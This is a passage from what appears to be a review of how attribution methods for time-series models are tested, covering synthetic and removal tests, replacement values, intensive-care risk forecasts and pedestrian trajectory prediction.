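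Some newer methods find planted patterns more reliably, at least in series with one channel. Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX, which scores stretches that match learned shapes, on four artificial datasets. Its area was on average 58 percent higher than the next-best method's. On one dataset it was 0.64 against 0.48, and on another 0.81 against 0.64. ShapeX did slightly worse on precision alone. In the same comparison, TimeX++ had an area of 0.64 when the planted shapes were taller than the background but only 0.37 when they had the same height, which suggests that it tends to mark outliers as important.

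### Two tests, opposite results

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, applied both kinds of test to the same scores. Each series has one channel and 150 time steps of random noise, with one pattern added at a random place. The pattern is a raised level, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. The two categories differ only in the pattern's strength (1 or 2) in four datasets, and only in its length (30 or 60 time steps) in the other four.

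Two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, were trained on 1,000 series from each dataset. Both classified at least 90 percent of the 300 test series correctly, except on pulses of different strength, where InceptionTime reached only 72 percent. Scores were then computed with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, a form of one-at-a-time removal.

For the synthetic test, they adjusted the precision-recall area A for the share q of the series that the pattern occupies:

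(A − q) / (1 − q)

Random scores get about 0 and perfect ones get 1. An area of 0.7 becomes 0.5 for a pattern of 60 time steps and 0.63 for one of 30, because the longer pattern is easier to find by chance.

For the removal test, they overwrote readings one after another, once starting with the highest-scored reading and once with the lowest. They stopped after as many readings as the pattern contains. The degradation score is the average gap between the two sequences:

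DS = (1/m) Σᵢ [pᵢ(lowest first) − pᵢ(highest first)]

where pᵢ is the predicted probability after i readings and m is the number of readings overwritten. A positive value means that overwriting the highly scored readings did more damage.

The two tests often disagreed about which category the methods explained better. The synthetic test favored the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal test favored the weaker or shorter one in six. The average rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and the category. If the scores for a series did well on one test, they were therefore hardly more likely to do well on the other.

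Baer and colleagues used occlusion to explain the predictions of a ResNet that had to distinguish strong waves from weak ones. The scores located the strong waves much better than the weak ones (0.68 against 0.31). But in the removal test, which overwrote readings with zeros, the same scores did much better on the weak waves (0.56 against 0.23). With InceptionTime, the scores did better on the strong waves in both tests, though by only 0.01 in the removal test. The disagreement between the tests therefore depends partly on the network.

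Baer and colleagues conclude that attribution methods work better for some categories than for others, because both tests showed differences between categories. However, if this were the only cause, both tests should show better results for the same category. Something else must also affect the results of at least one test, and the experiment can't identify which test. Averaging over both categories would have hidden this disagreement.

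### Patterns that the model uses only in part

A synthetic test assumes that the model uses the whole planted segment, but a model can be accurate without doing so. Suppose a series has a raised level for 60 time steps, and a network recognizes it from the jumps at the two ends. If the network uses five readings at each end, a faithful explanation marks only 10 of the 60 readings, and the test would count the other 50 as missed.

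Something like this may have happened in the experiments with raised levels, where the scores did poorly on both tests. Baer and colleagues suggest that the methods marked the points where the level changed instead of the whole stretch. They acknowledge that a model may rely on those few points, or on subtle patterns planted by accident. *TIMING* makes the same objection to synthetic tests in general.

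Changing parts of the input and checking the prediction can help show which readings the model uses. If changing the middle 50 readings has no effect on the prediction, the test should not require high scores there. This check can still mislead if the middle and the ends are each enough for the prediction, because the network may use both, and changing only the middle may then have no effect.

A method that marks unusual shapes can find planted segments without reflecting what the model does. A randomization check can detect this by replacing the network's learned parameters with random ones, which should greatly change the scores from a faithful method. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) ran this check in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* on Ra-NEM, their method for explaining image classifiers. The average rank correlation between the scores before and after was 0.05, so the scores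 evidently depended on what the network had learned, though the check can't show that they were correct.

### Removing readings in order of their scores

The simplest removal test overwrites a fixed share of the readings and records the new prediction. InterpretTime, which Turbé and colleagues introduced in 2023, repeats this for shares from 5 to 100 percent. At each step, it makes one copy of the series without the top-scored readings and another without the rest. It then computes the relative loss

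(S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X)

where S is the model's probability for the category it originally predicted, X is the original series and X̄ is the altered one. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the loss is 0.25. A good explanation leads to a large loss in the first copy and a small one in the second. One summary measure, AUCSE, uses only the top-scored readings, and another, the F-score, balances both copies.

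Insertion and deletion curves plot the model's prediction as readings are gradually restored or overwritten. Deletion starts with the original series and overwrites the highest-scored readings first. Insertion starts with a fully overwritten series and restores readings in the same order. A good explanation produces a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

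For example, suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.8 with one particular quarter of her readings and 0.1 without it, whatever other readings are deleted. If a method ranks this quarter first, the risk falls to 0.1 at the first deletion and stays there, so the area under the deletion curve is about 0.19. If the method ranks it last, the risk stays at 0.8 until the final deletion and the area is about 0.71.

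Huang and colleagues ran a different version of the test on 112 public datasets. They overwrote the lowest-scored readings first and measured how well the model could still tell the true categories apart. ShapeX's scores preserved this ability best on average. The large number of datasets is an advantage, but the measure depends on the correct answers as well as on the model. If a hospital model relies on a misleading recording artifact, a poor explanation might give the artifact a low score. Overwriting it early might then improve the model's performance, which would count in the explanation's favor. *TIMING* raises this problem with accuracy-based tests and measures changes in the model's own predictions instead.

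Ismail and colleagues had already found that a steep fall in a model's accuracy after readings are replaced is weak evidence for an attribution method. In most of their tests, the methods that caused the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall. The replacement values came from the distribution that generated the data, so unrealistic values can't easily explain this result.

### Eight segmentations compared

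*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* used InterpretTime and the insertion and deletion curves to compare eight ways of segmenting a series. One divided the series into segments of equal length, and the others placed boundaries where the data changed. The study estimated each segment's Shapley value by sampling. The five datasets covered two kinds of hand movement, eye movements, a weightlifting exercise and the brightness of stars, with between 150 and 4,767 time steps per series. The four classifiers were ResNet, a random forest, and MiniRocket and QUANT, which first convert a series into many simple features.

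The choice of segmentation made little difference for most combinations of dataset and classifier. Using segments of equal length usually worked as well as the other rules or better, and it requires no computation. One reason is that the other rules often produced segments of similar lengths. The star data were the main exception, because three of the rules split them into a mix of very long and very short segments. With ResNet, these three rules did worse than the others in one version of InterpretTime and better in another. Dividing each segment's score by its length also helped most on the star and eye-movement data, whose segments varied most in length.

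The number of segments plausibly matters more than the rule for placing them, as the study concludes, because a few long segments can't locate a short event no matter where their boundaries are. But the study's charts compare only segmentation rules, replacement values and test settings. None varies the number of segments while keeping the rule fixed, so a hospital can't use them to decide whether to divide a patient's day into 12 segments or 48.

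ShapeX's scores were worse with equal-length segments than with its learned segments, but the learned segments, unlike those from change-point rules, depend on what distinguishes the categories. Huang and colleagues were also testing their own method and made this comparison on only two datasets. For now, equal lengths are a reasonable default, and a more elaborate segmentation should be used only if it outperforms them on the model in question.

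### When the two measures disagree

*An Empirical Evaluation* found several cases in which InterpretTime and the insertion and deletion curves supported different choices. The curves rank readings by the size of their scores, whereas InterpretTime ignores readings with zero or negative scores. InterpretTime replaces readings with random noise or averages, while the curves use the average series of the category that is least like the original prediction, according to the model.

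The disagreements concerned which replacement values to use when computing the Shapley values. For MiniRocket on one of the hand-movement datasets, averages did better on the curves and zeros did better on InterpretTime. The researchers followed InterpretTime's steps and found that the classifier's accuracy fell slightly and then rose again as they overwrote more of the series. InterpretTime is built on the assumption that accuracy keeps falling, so its low result for averages here is weak evidence against the explanation.

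For MiniRocket on the weightlifting data, averages always scored better than zeros on the curves. On InterpretTime, zeros scored better with two of the four ways of overwriting readings, and averages with the other two. For ResNet on the star data, most of the segmentations scored about the same on the curves. On InterpretTime, zeros scored better when it overwrote readings with the overall average, and averages scored better when it used local averages.

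The original InterpretTime adds noise to the training data to prepare the model for overwritten readings. The comparison left out this step because it made the non-neural classifiers less accurate. The researchers think the omission may explain the inconsistent results. If so, InterpretTime is suitable mainly for neural networks that can be trained with noise, which would exclude a model that a hospital has bought and can't retrain.

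### Effects that cancel out

Overwriting many readings at once can also hide their importance, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 50 percent, with her low blood pressure adding 30 percentage points and her stable kidney function subtracting 30. Overwriting both readings leaves the risk at 50 percent, so a method that correctly ranks them first seems to have picked two irrelevant readings. A worse method, whose top two readings each add 10 points, scores higher because overwriting them changes the risk by 20 points.

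If the test overwrites the two readings in turn, the risk falls from 50 to 20 percent and then returns to 50, a total movement of 60 points. *TIMING* uses this idea to define the cumulative prediction difference:

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

Here xₖ is the series after the test has overwritten the k readings with the largest absolute scores, and F(xₖ) is the list of predicted probabilities. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes across all categories. In the example, the probabilities of death and survival each change by 0.3 at both steps, so the CPD is 1.2. A second measure, cumulative prediction preservation, overwrites the lowest-scored readings first, and lower values are better.

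The difference between the tests matters in practice. *TIMING* compared them on MIMIC-III, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital, using a network that predicts death from 48 hours of intensive-care data. The older test overwrites 10 percent of the readings at once and measures how many predictions stay the same.

| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | CPD for 50 readings (higher is better) |
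|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| ExtremalMask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, ranked by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

The two rows for Integrated Gradients use the same scores, ranked by size in one and by sign in the other. Ranking by sign puts all the readings that raised the prediction first, so their effects add up when the test overwrites them together. This change alone made Integrated Gradients, an ordinary method from 2017, the best performer on the older test. ExtremalMask beats TIMING and Integrated Gradients ranked by size on that test, but falls behind both when the effects can't cancel.

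The second measure helps explain the reversal. The predictions still changed considerably when the test started with the readings that the mask-learning methods had scored lowest. This fits the tendency of these methods to give a score of zero to readings that had lowered the prediction.

The same team proposed TIMING and the CPD, so TIMING's first place needs independent confirmation. Its lead over Integrated Gradients is only 0.024, about the size of the standard error of either result. Integrated Gradients leads ExtremalMask by much more, which supports the main finding that the older test underrated signed scores.

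*TIMING* warns that a method could inflate its CPD by alternately removing readings that raise and lower the prediction. This can work partly because a predicted risk close to zero has little room to fall. If the first readings removed all raise the risk, the prediction drops towards zero and later removals have little visible effect. Alternating keeps the risk near the middle. The CPD also counts every change in the prediction, including erratic responses to unrealistic inputs.

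In the synthetic tests in *TIMING*, which method does better can depend on the measure. In one dataset, the outcome is determined by one of three channels at a time, and that channel changes. ExtremalMask found many more of the informative readings than TIMING, with a recall measure of 0.75 against 0.43, and was slightly more precise. TIMING had the higher CPD, 0.21 against 0.17. On these results, a developer who wants a complete list of informative readings would choose ExtremalMask, while one who wants the readings that move the prediction most would choose TIMING.

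A segment score of zero can be correct when opposite effects cancel within the segment. If the low blood pressure and the stable kidney function belong to one segment, their combined effect is zero, and so is the correct score. Under the CPD, the two readings would count as important and the zero as a mistake. A fairer test would be to overwrite whole segments in turn and add up the changes. This keeps opposite effects in different segments from canceling without requiring one score to describe two effects.

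### Replacement values can decide the winner

A removal test needs replacement values, as many attribution methods do, and it can favor methods that treat missing inputs the same way. For example, consider a model that computes a weighted sum of two inputs, with weights 1 and 5 and values 10 and 1. Replacing each input with zero changes the output by 10 and 5, respectively, which ranks the first input as more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each input changes the output by an average of 0.5 and 2.5, which ranks the second as more important.

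Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this result for weighted sums. Integrated Gradients and occlusion rank the inputs in the best possible order when the test replaces inputs with zeros, but plain gradients do so when it adds noise to them. Which methods rank best for the same model therefore depends only on how the test changes the inputs.

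They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier. The ranking by deletion curves changed substantially with the replacement values. The ranking by insertion curves was steadier because these curves mostly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again, which also makes the ranking less reliable. An insertion curve starts from a fully overwritten image, and 80 percent of its score came from images that were still far from the network's training data. A test that starts with a fully overwritten week of a patient's data could have the same problem.

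None of the replacement values that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the images realistic. They propose generating an image for which the features in one of the network's last layers are all zero. This balanced the two goals better, but it requires access to the network's internal values and must be repeated for each network.

The hospital records in *TIMING* show a similar effect in time series. When the test replaced 10 percent of the readings with zeros, TIMING had a CPD of 0.60, ahead of Integrated Gradients with 0.55 and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, with 0.52. When the test used averages instead, the results were 0.25, 0.24 and 0.25, so TIMING no longer led. On data from a simulated boiler, TIMING was clearly ahead with both replacements. The boiler result is better evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on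 whether the test uses zeros or averages.

Møller and colleagues found a more stable ranking. They measured the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve for three methods on an image classifier, using noise, zeros and blurring as replacements. The results varied with the replacement, but Ra-NEM always came first, RISE second and Integrated Gradients third. This is compatible with Picard and colleagues' results, since there were only three methods, with large gaps between them. The choice of replacement is most likely to change the order of methods that are close together, as is often the case when a new method claims a small improvement.

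### Methods trained toward the test

Another explanation for Ra-NEM's first place is that Møller and colleagues trained it to optimize the insertion and deletion curves directly, with the same three kinds of replacement they later used to compare the methods. It averaged 0.49 across four classifiers, compared with 0.42 for RISE and 0.37 for Integrated Gradients. This shows that a network can learn to do well on the test, but treating the result as independent evidence of faithfulness would be circular.

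They therefore also used other checks, including the randomization check. Another check measured the smallest share of the image that must be overwritten to change the classifier's prediction. On ResNet50, the share was 17 percent for Ra-NEM, 24 percent for RISE and 31 percent for Integrated Gradients. This measure is still closely related to the training goal, because it also involves overwriting the top-ranked parts.

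The same caution applies to *TimeSeg*, which reports that its selected segments match or surpass those of earlier methods when a model is given only those segments. A summary on the website Paper Notes lists an F1 score on annotated heartbeats of 0.74 for *TimeSeg* and 0.59 for TimeX++. F1 combines precision and recall for one fixed selection. The summary also reports that allowing only one segment per series lowered *TimeSeg*'s score to 0.50, so a single segment often failed to cover the annotated parts. These F1 scores aren't comparable with ShapeX's 0.72 on heartbeats, which is an area computed over all cutoffs.

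According to the same summary, TimeSeg had much larger leads in removal tests. During training, TimeSeg earns a reward when adding a segment to an otherwise overwritten series restores the model's prediction, so a removal test that keeps only the selected segments measures nearly the same thing it was trained to do. The heartbeat annotations are more independent of the training, but comparing the scores with them tests plausibility rather than whether the scores match the model.

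### Testing an alarm model

A team that wants to use segment scores with an alarm model has to run these tests on its own network, because the results above vary with the model and the data. A planted pattern can show whether a method misses something the model responds to. For example, the team could lower the blood pressure readings for one hour in the records of stable patients and query the model. If the predicted risk rises, that hour should get a high positive score when the original readings are used as the replacement values. If the risk doesn't change, the model isn't responding to the planted pattern, so the test can't be used to judge the scores. A success shows only that the method can detect this kind of pattern, so the team would need to repeat the test with slow declines, brief spikes and changes in several channels.

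A removal test overwrites segments of real patients' data and can show whether segments with high scores affect predictions more than other segments do. The high-scoring segments should be compared with randomly chosen segments of the same length, since overwriting any long segment may change the prediction. Repeating the test with different kinds of replacement values helps to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of an unrealistic input. If the ranking of two attribution methods reverses when segments are replaced with averages instead of zeros, the test hasn't established which method is more faithful.

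Results also need to be reported separately for alarms and for low-risk predictions. Positive labels are rare in the Bern data, so an average over all predictions would mostly measure how well the method explains why there was no alarm. A method could do well on that average and still fail on most of the alarms that a nurse would want explained. Baer and colleagues found large differences between categories even with equal numbers of series in each.

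## Explaining forecasts of deterioration in intensive care

Yadav and Subbian tested 14 attribution methods on a model that predicts circulatory failure, to see how well the methods work when the risk estimate and the scores are updated every five minutes. The model is a network they trained on 23,643 stays from the Bern data. It has about 28,600 learned parameters, compared with 1.64 million in the benchmark's best network, but it predicted failure much better (an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.68 against 0.35). The network is causal, meaning each prediction can use only data from up to that moment.

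### Two maps, five minutes apart

The scores for one prediction form a map with a cell for each channel at each time step. Nine of the methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, compute a separate map for every prediction. Yadav and Subbian chose two patients with complete seven-day records and more than one episode of failure. They compared each patient's maps for two neighboring time steps during an episode. The maps differed sharply, although Yadav and Subbian had expected them to be similar because a patient who is already in failure should hardly change in five minutes.

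The gradient-based methods also gave their highest scores to the current time step and left the past almost blank, which may explain part of the difference. If a model relies mainly on the newest readings, the map for step 199 has its high scores in column 199, and the map for step 200 has them in column 200. These maps differ when compared column by column but are identical when the columns are counted back from the moment of prediction. The Bern data make this pattern likely because the newest column always contains the latest known value of every channel. Comparing the maps by clock time therefore can't show whether they differ because the scores are erratic or because the model always relies on the latest data.

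Occlusion and similar methods gave nonzero scores to readings taken after the prediction, which should all score zero in a causal network. Yadav and Subbian describe this as a violation of clinical causality but don't trace its source. Developers can use these scores as a quick check, since a nonzero score for a later reading means either that the calculation is wrong or that the network has access to future data.

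### Whether smooth scores are better

Yadav and Subbian preferred the two methods that learn masks, Dynamask and ExtremalMask. These methods' scores changed gradually and rose shortly before failure began, which fits the idea that a patient's condition develops over hours. FIT's scores changed abruptly, but FIT should produce high scores only when the prediction changes.

The evidence for masks is weak. Dynamask's jump penalty makes its scores look smooth whether or not they reflect what the network does. Fitting the mask to a network with random parameters would show how much of the smoothness comes from the penalty. The comparison was also uneven because each mask method produced one map for the whole week, so nobody compared its maps for two neighboring predictions, where the other methods had failed. A mask fitted to a whole week is also available only after the week ends, which is too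 late for an alarm.

Yadav and Subbian judged the maps of two patients by eye and ran no removal tests. The time steps they compared lie within episodes of failure, although the task excludes patients who are already in failure, so no hospital would use the network's output at those steps as a forecast.

Later tests on other hospital records had mixed results. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared Dynamask with Integrated Gradients on five networks. On all five, overwriting the readings that Dynamask scored highest changed the predictions less than overwriting those that Integrated Gradients scored highest. Dynamask's scores also matched signs of severe organ dysfunction no better than chance. That comparison did not include ExtremalMask, which did better than Integrated Gradients in a removal test in *Delta-XAI*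 (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025).

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also builds the preference for smooth scores into a formal measure. A method gets the top mark of 1 for reliability over time if its scores change perfectly smoothly, though the paper allows for abrupt changes at genuine events, such as a sudden shift in the data. However, a method that gave every input the same score at all times would also get a 1, even if it never queried the model. Genuine events are common in intensive care. When a new lactate result arrives, the reasons for the model's forecast can change within one time step, and faithful scores have to change with them.

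### Explaining a change in risk

A 50 percent risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is good news if the estimate was 90 percent an hour ago and alarming if it was 10 percent. Kim and colleagues use this example to argue that clinicians often need an explanation of the change. An obvious approach is to compute the scores at both times and subtract them. They proved that this works for methods that are linear and complete, such as Integrated Gradients, as long as the replacement values stay the same. For a model that receives a fixed window of recent data, the change from time T₁ to time T₂ is

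f(T₂) − f(T₁) = Σ φ(T₂) over new readings + Σ [φ(T₂) − φ(T₁)] over shared readings − Σ φ(T₁) over dropped readings

where f is the predicted risk and φ is a reading's score at the time in brackets. Suppose the window covers 48 hours and a patient's risk rises from 30 to 42 percent. The new readings add 5 points, and older readings count for 4 points more than before. The other 3 points come from a reassuring reading that had lowered the risk by 3 points and is now too old for the window. A nurse who looked only at the new readings would never find the reason for that part of the rise. In the Bern task, the model keeps all the data from the stay so far, so nothing drops out.

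The subtraction fails for masks, whose values don't add up to the risk. When Kim and colleagues subtracted one Dynamask mask from another, overwriting the top-ranked readings had almost no effect on the change in risk. The effect was more than 80 times larger when they fitted a mask directly to the difference between the two predictions. A hospital that used masks to explain changes would therefore have to fit a new mask for every pair of times it compared.

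Kim and colleagues also developed a version of Integrated Gradients called SWING. It follows a path through the patient's own earlier data instead of starting from zeros, so the model mostly receives realistic inputs. The scores add up to the change in predicted risk. SWING did best on most of their removal measures for MIMIC-III, and explaining one change took about a third of a second. *DeltaSHAP*, from some of the same researchers, adapts Shapley values to explain these changes.

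Explaining a rise in risk is an older idea. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, designed scores for a doctor who last saw the patient at a particular time. Their method also uses Integrated Gradients, but the replacement values are the last results from before that visit. Suppose the doctor came at 1:30 p.m., and the patient's temperature was 100.1°F at 1:00, 100.2°F at 2:00 and 100.9°F at 3:00. The method replaces both later readings with 100.1°F and leaves their times unchanged.

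In a patient with suspected sepsis, the predicted risk of death rose from 62 to 86 percent. The method selected a mean blood pressure of 74, which was well below the patient's earlier 95, though not an emergency in itself. A simpler method, based on how often each result coincides with death across all patients, picked a high temperature and an oxygen level of 100 percent. The oxygen level was already 100 percent before the risk rose, so it could not explain the change.

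Across 40 alerts, a doctor and two medical students judged 57 percent of the method's top three results to be signs of deterioration, compared with 52 percent for the simpler method, a difference well within the margin of error. In another test, the network had to detect kidney injury, which the researchers defined by creatinine (a waste product in the blood) and urine output. The method gave its top score to one of these two measurements in 55 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for random choices.

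These scores don't account for the whole rise. If b is the record with the old results in place of the new ones, then

rise = [p(now) − p(b)] + [p(b) − p(then)]

where p is the predicted risk. The scores add up to the first bracket only. Suppose the risk rises from 20 to 50 percent, and the model gives 32 percent for b. The scores then divide 18 points among the new results. The other 12 points reflect the passage of time and the fact that staff ordered new tests.

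### What the timing of a test reveals

The decision to order a test can be more informative than its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 types of laboratory test. They used simple models to predict whether a patient would be alive about three years later. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival after adjusting for age, sex and race. They also compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test). Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests for which either kind of information helped.

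For example, patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. had a three-year survival rate of 85.4 percent, lower than that of patients tested at 4 p.m. whose count was abnormally low (93.0 percent) or high (91.4 percent). Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried. Hospital inpatients are also more likely than clinic patients to be tested early in the morning, but Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only part of the difference.

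Intensive care staff take measurements around the clock, so the hour of a test is probably less informative there than in the hospital as a whole, but the frequency of testing can still mislead. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to staff taking more samples from sicker patients.

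Scoring only the measured values can hide a model's reliance on clinicians' testing habits. Suppose a model receives each test result, the time since the previous test, and a marker that a test took place. After a normal white-cell count at 4 a.m., it estimates a patient's risk of deterioration at 30 percent. Replacing the count with an average value lowers the estimate to 29 percent, so the value scores 1 point. Deleting the whole test, including its marker and time, lowers the estimate to 18 percent. The decision to test therefore accounts for the other 11 points, but a chart of the scores for measured values would make the test look unimportant.

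Filling in missing values doesn't remove this information. In the Bern data, a lactate series that changes every hour shows that staff are testing hourly, while one that stays flat for eight hours suggests that staff aren't worried about the patient. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate network to fill in missing laboratory values, but notes that the prediction model still had partial access to the pattern of measurements.

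Explanation methods can also give filled-in values the importance scores that real measurements should receive. Kim and colleagues describe a case in which a patient's predicted risk rises from 80 to 85 percent although every value at the latest time step is copied from an earlier time step. Standard methods may give these copies high scores because many models emphasize recent inputs. Kim and colleagues call such scores wrong, but the scores may be faithful to a model that relies on the latest time step. Even so, they are not evidence that something happened to the patient at that time.

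### Treatment that looks like a cause

Hardt and colleagues give the example of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with shock. The drug is associated with a high risk of death because the sickest patients receive it, but it lowers that risk. A faithful score for the drug can be large and positive, and a reader who assumed the drug was causing the decline might conclude that stopping it would help.

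Treatment can also change the meaning of a measurement. One patient's breathing volume of 500 milliliters received a high risk score even though that volume is normal. Staff record this measurement only for patients on a ventilator, who are sicker on average. But when Hardt and colleagues compared only ventilated patients, 500 milliliters was still associated with higher risk. This was because doctors can set a ventilator to a fixed volume, commonly 500 milliliters, or a fixed pressure, and they choose a fixed volume more often in serious cases.

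In the circulatory-failure task, one criterion for failure is receiving a drug that supports the circulation, so the model partly forecasts whether staff will decide to give that drug. A high importance score for a sign that doctors are preparing to start the drug may accurately explain a good forecast, but it reveals little about why the patient is getting worse.

One response is to leave treatments out of the explanation. Hardt and colleagues showed only laboratory results and vital signs from an approved list. However, they computed the scores on different models from the one that raised the alerts, and they acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to the alerts. If the alerting model relied mainly on norepinephrine, the doctor would see a plausible list of blood tests but not the drug. Showing treatments under their own heading, with a warning that they may be responses to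 illness, would let the doctor see the drug too.

### Scores for learned concepts

Clinicians think about treatments and measurements together, as in "shock that requires drugs to maintain blood pressure". Yeo and colleagues developed TI-SAE, a method that scores such patterns without requiring experts to label them in the training data. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's internal values from a small number of recurring patterns.

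TI-SAE learns 1,280 patterns, which Yeo and colleagues call concepts. Each has weights for a few channels and up to four windows of time in a given patient. A window has soft edges, with the shape

g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is its center and σ its width. The method rebuilds the original network's internal description of channel v at time t as

Ĥ(t, v) = b + Σₖ Aₖ(t) Wₖᵥ Pₖ

Aₖ(t) is the strength of concept k at time t, which is close to zero outside the concept's chosen windows. Wₖᵥ is the concept's weight for the channel, Pₖ is the pattern it contributes, and b is a constant. A second network, the selector, then learns which windows matter for the prediction. Training rewards it for choosing windows that preserve the prediction when only they remain and weaken it when they are removed. Finally, a language model names each concept based on the patients in whom it was strongest.

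The tests used the first 48 hours of 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from its successor, MIMIC-IV. Five networks predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays longer than a week. The table shows the average change in the prediction as Yeo and colleagues overwrote more and more of the highest-scored measurements. Higher values are better.

| Network | TI-SAE | Two-step rescaling (Ismail and colleagues) | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | Random scores |
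|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE did best on four of the five networks but poorly on STraTS, which mixes information from different channels so thoroughly that the method can't attribute it to individual channels. Some of the lead may be due to the similarity between the selector's training goal and the removal test, although the test overwrites the original measurements and the training works on internal values. The replacement values were the patient's nearest other readings from the same channel, so the altered record still showed that a measurement had been taken. These results therefore don't measure how much the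 networks relied on the timing of measurements.

Without the restriction to a few channels per concept, TI-SAE lost 58 to 75 percent of its effect in the removal test. Removing the time windows made little difference to that test but made the concepts much harder to read. In this method, dividing time into meaningful stretches helped people understand the scores without making them noticeably more faithful.

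The concepts are fairly stable. When Yeo and colleagues retrained the selector on the same concepts, about 53 of its top 64 choices stayed the same. Concepts learned from MIMIC-III also worked almost as well on later patients in MIMIC-IV, but both datasets come from the same hospital, where testing and treatment habits may have changed little.

The concept names are less certain. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of a sample of 30 names between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5 on average. Much of TI-SAE's advantage in written explanations disappeared without the names, and Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model can write a fluent medical explanation from almost any source. Concepts linked to a high risk of death included shock that depends on blood-pressure drugs. A clinician can tell from this name that the model combines the drug and the illness, but can't separate their effects. The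 selector also receives the share of each window that contains measurements, so it may select a concept partly because staff were watching the patient closely.

### Many explanations, few tests of their use

Most published models for intensive care come with much simpler explanations. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis. Some form of explanation appeared in 64 of them, most often using Shapley values. The usual result was a single ranking of features for a whole group of patients, which can't show a doctor which hours of one patient's record raised the predicted risk. Only six of the studies relied mainly on deep learning, while 44 used boosting, which combines many small decision trees and usually works on tables of summary values.

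The features most often ranked as important included lactate and the use of blood-pressure drugs, so the problem of mistaking treatment for a cause affects these rankings too. The evidence is also narrow, since 69 of the 75 studies used data from the MIMIC collections. Mazza and colleagues judged 45 studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of weaknesses in the analysis. Only three studies evaluated a model prospectively, on patients as new cases came in. Few connected their explanations to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or any change in what clinicians did.

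## Explaining forecasts of movement in autonomous driving

Researchers can check a forecast of a pedestrian's path within seconds, whereas a hospital may have to wait 12 hours to learn whether a forecast of circulatory failure was right. Recorded traffic scenes already include the path the pedestrian took, so researchers can score a part of the input by how much it changed the forecast or by how much it changed the forecast's error.

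### Inputs, outputs and errors

A trajectory predictor forecasts the path of one road user, the target. It receives the past tracks of the target and its neighbors, and often a map. Most predictors share a design that Makansi and colleagues describe. One part of the network summarizes each track, another combines the neighbors' tracks with the target's, and the last turns the result into a forecast.

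The forecast usually consists of several possible paths, since a car approaching an intersection may turn or go straight. The error of one path is its average distance from the real path over all future time steps. When a network forecasts ten paths, researchers often report only the error of the path closest to the real one, called the best-of-ten error. This measure favors networks that cover many possibilities, but an autonomous car has to choose its own path before anyone knows which forecast is right.

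Whether a network looks useful can depend on how many paths it predicts for each pedestrian. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, 2024) tested four networks on recordings from a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia. With one path per pedestrian, none of the networks beat a rule that assumes the pedestrian keeps moving in a straight line at their latest velocity. The rule's error was 1.61 meters and the best network's was 1.75. With five paths, two of the four networks beat the rule.

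Methods can score a segment of one track or a road user's whole track. The scores depend on whether the method explains the forecast or its error. Suppose removing a neighbor moves the forecast from one meter left of the real path to one meter right of it. The forecast moves by two meters but its error stays the same, so the neighbor gets a score of zero if the method explains the error. Scores for the error also require the real path, so a car can't compute them while driving.

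### Whether neighbors matter

In 2021, Makansi and colleagues were the first to apply attribution to trajectory predictors. They used Shapley values to explain the prediction error, and removed the target's past by replacing it with a motionless track. Because few neighbors matter at any one moment, they kept only the score of the most helpful neighbor in each scene, then averaged these scores over scenes. As a check, they also scored a random road user added from another time or scene.

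On three common datasets of pedestrians and street traffic, the networks relied almost entirely on the target's own past. Even the most helpful neighbor scored close to zero, about the same as the random road user. Removing all neighbors left the error of one network, Trajectron++, unchanged on street scenes from Boston and Singapore, but removing the other players and the ball from recordings of professional basketball games raised its error by 36 percent. The network could evidently learn to use neighbors when they improved its forecasts.

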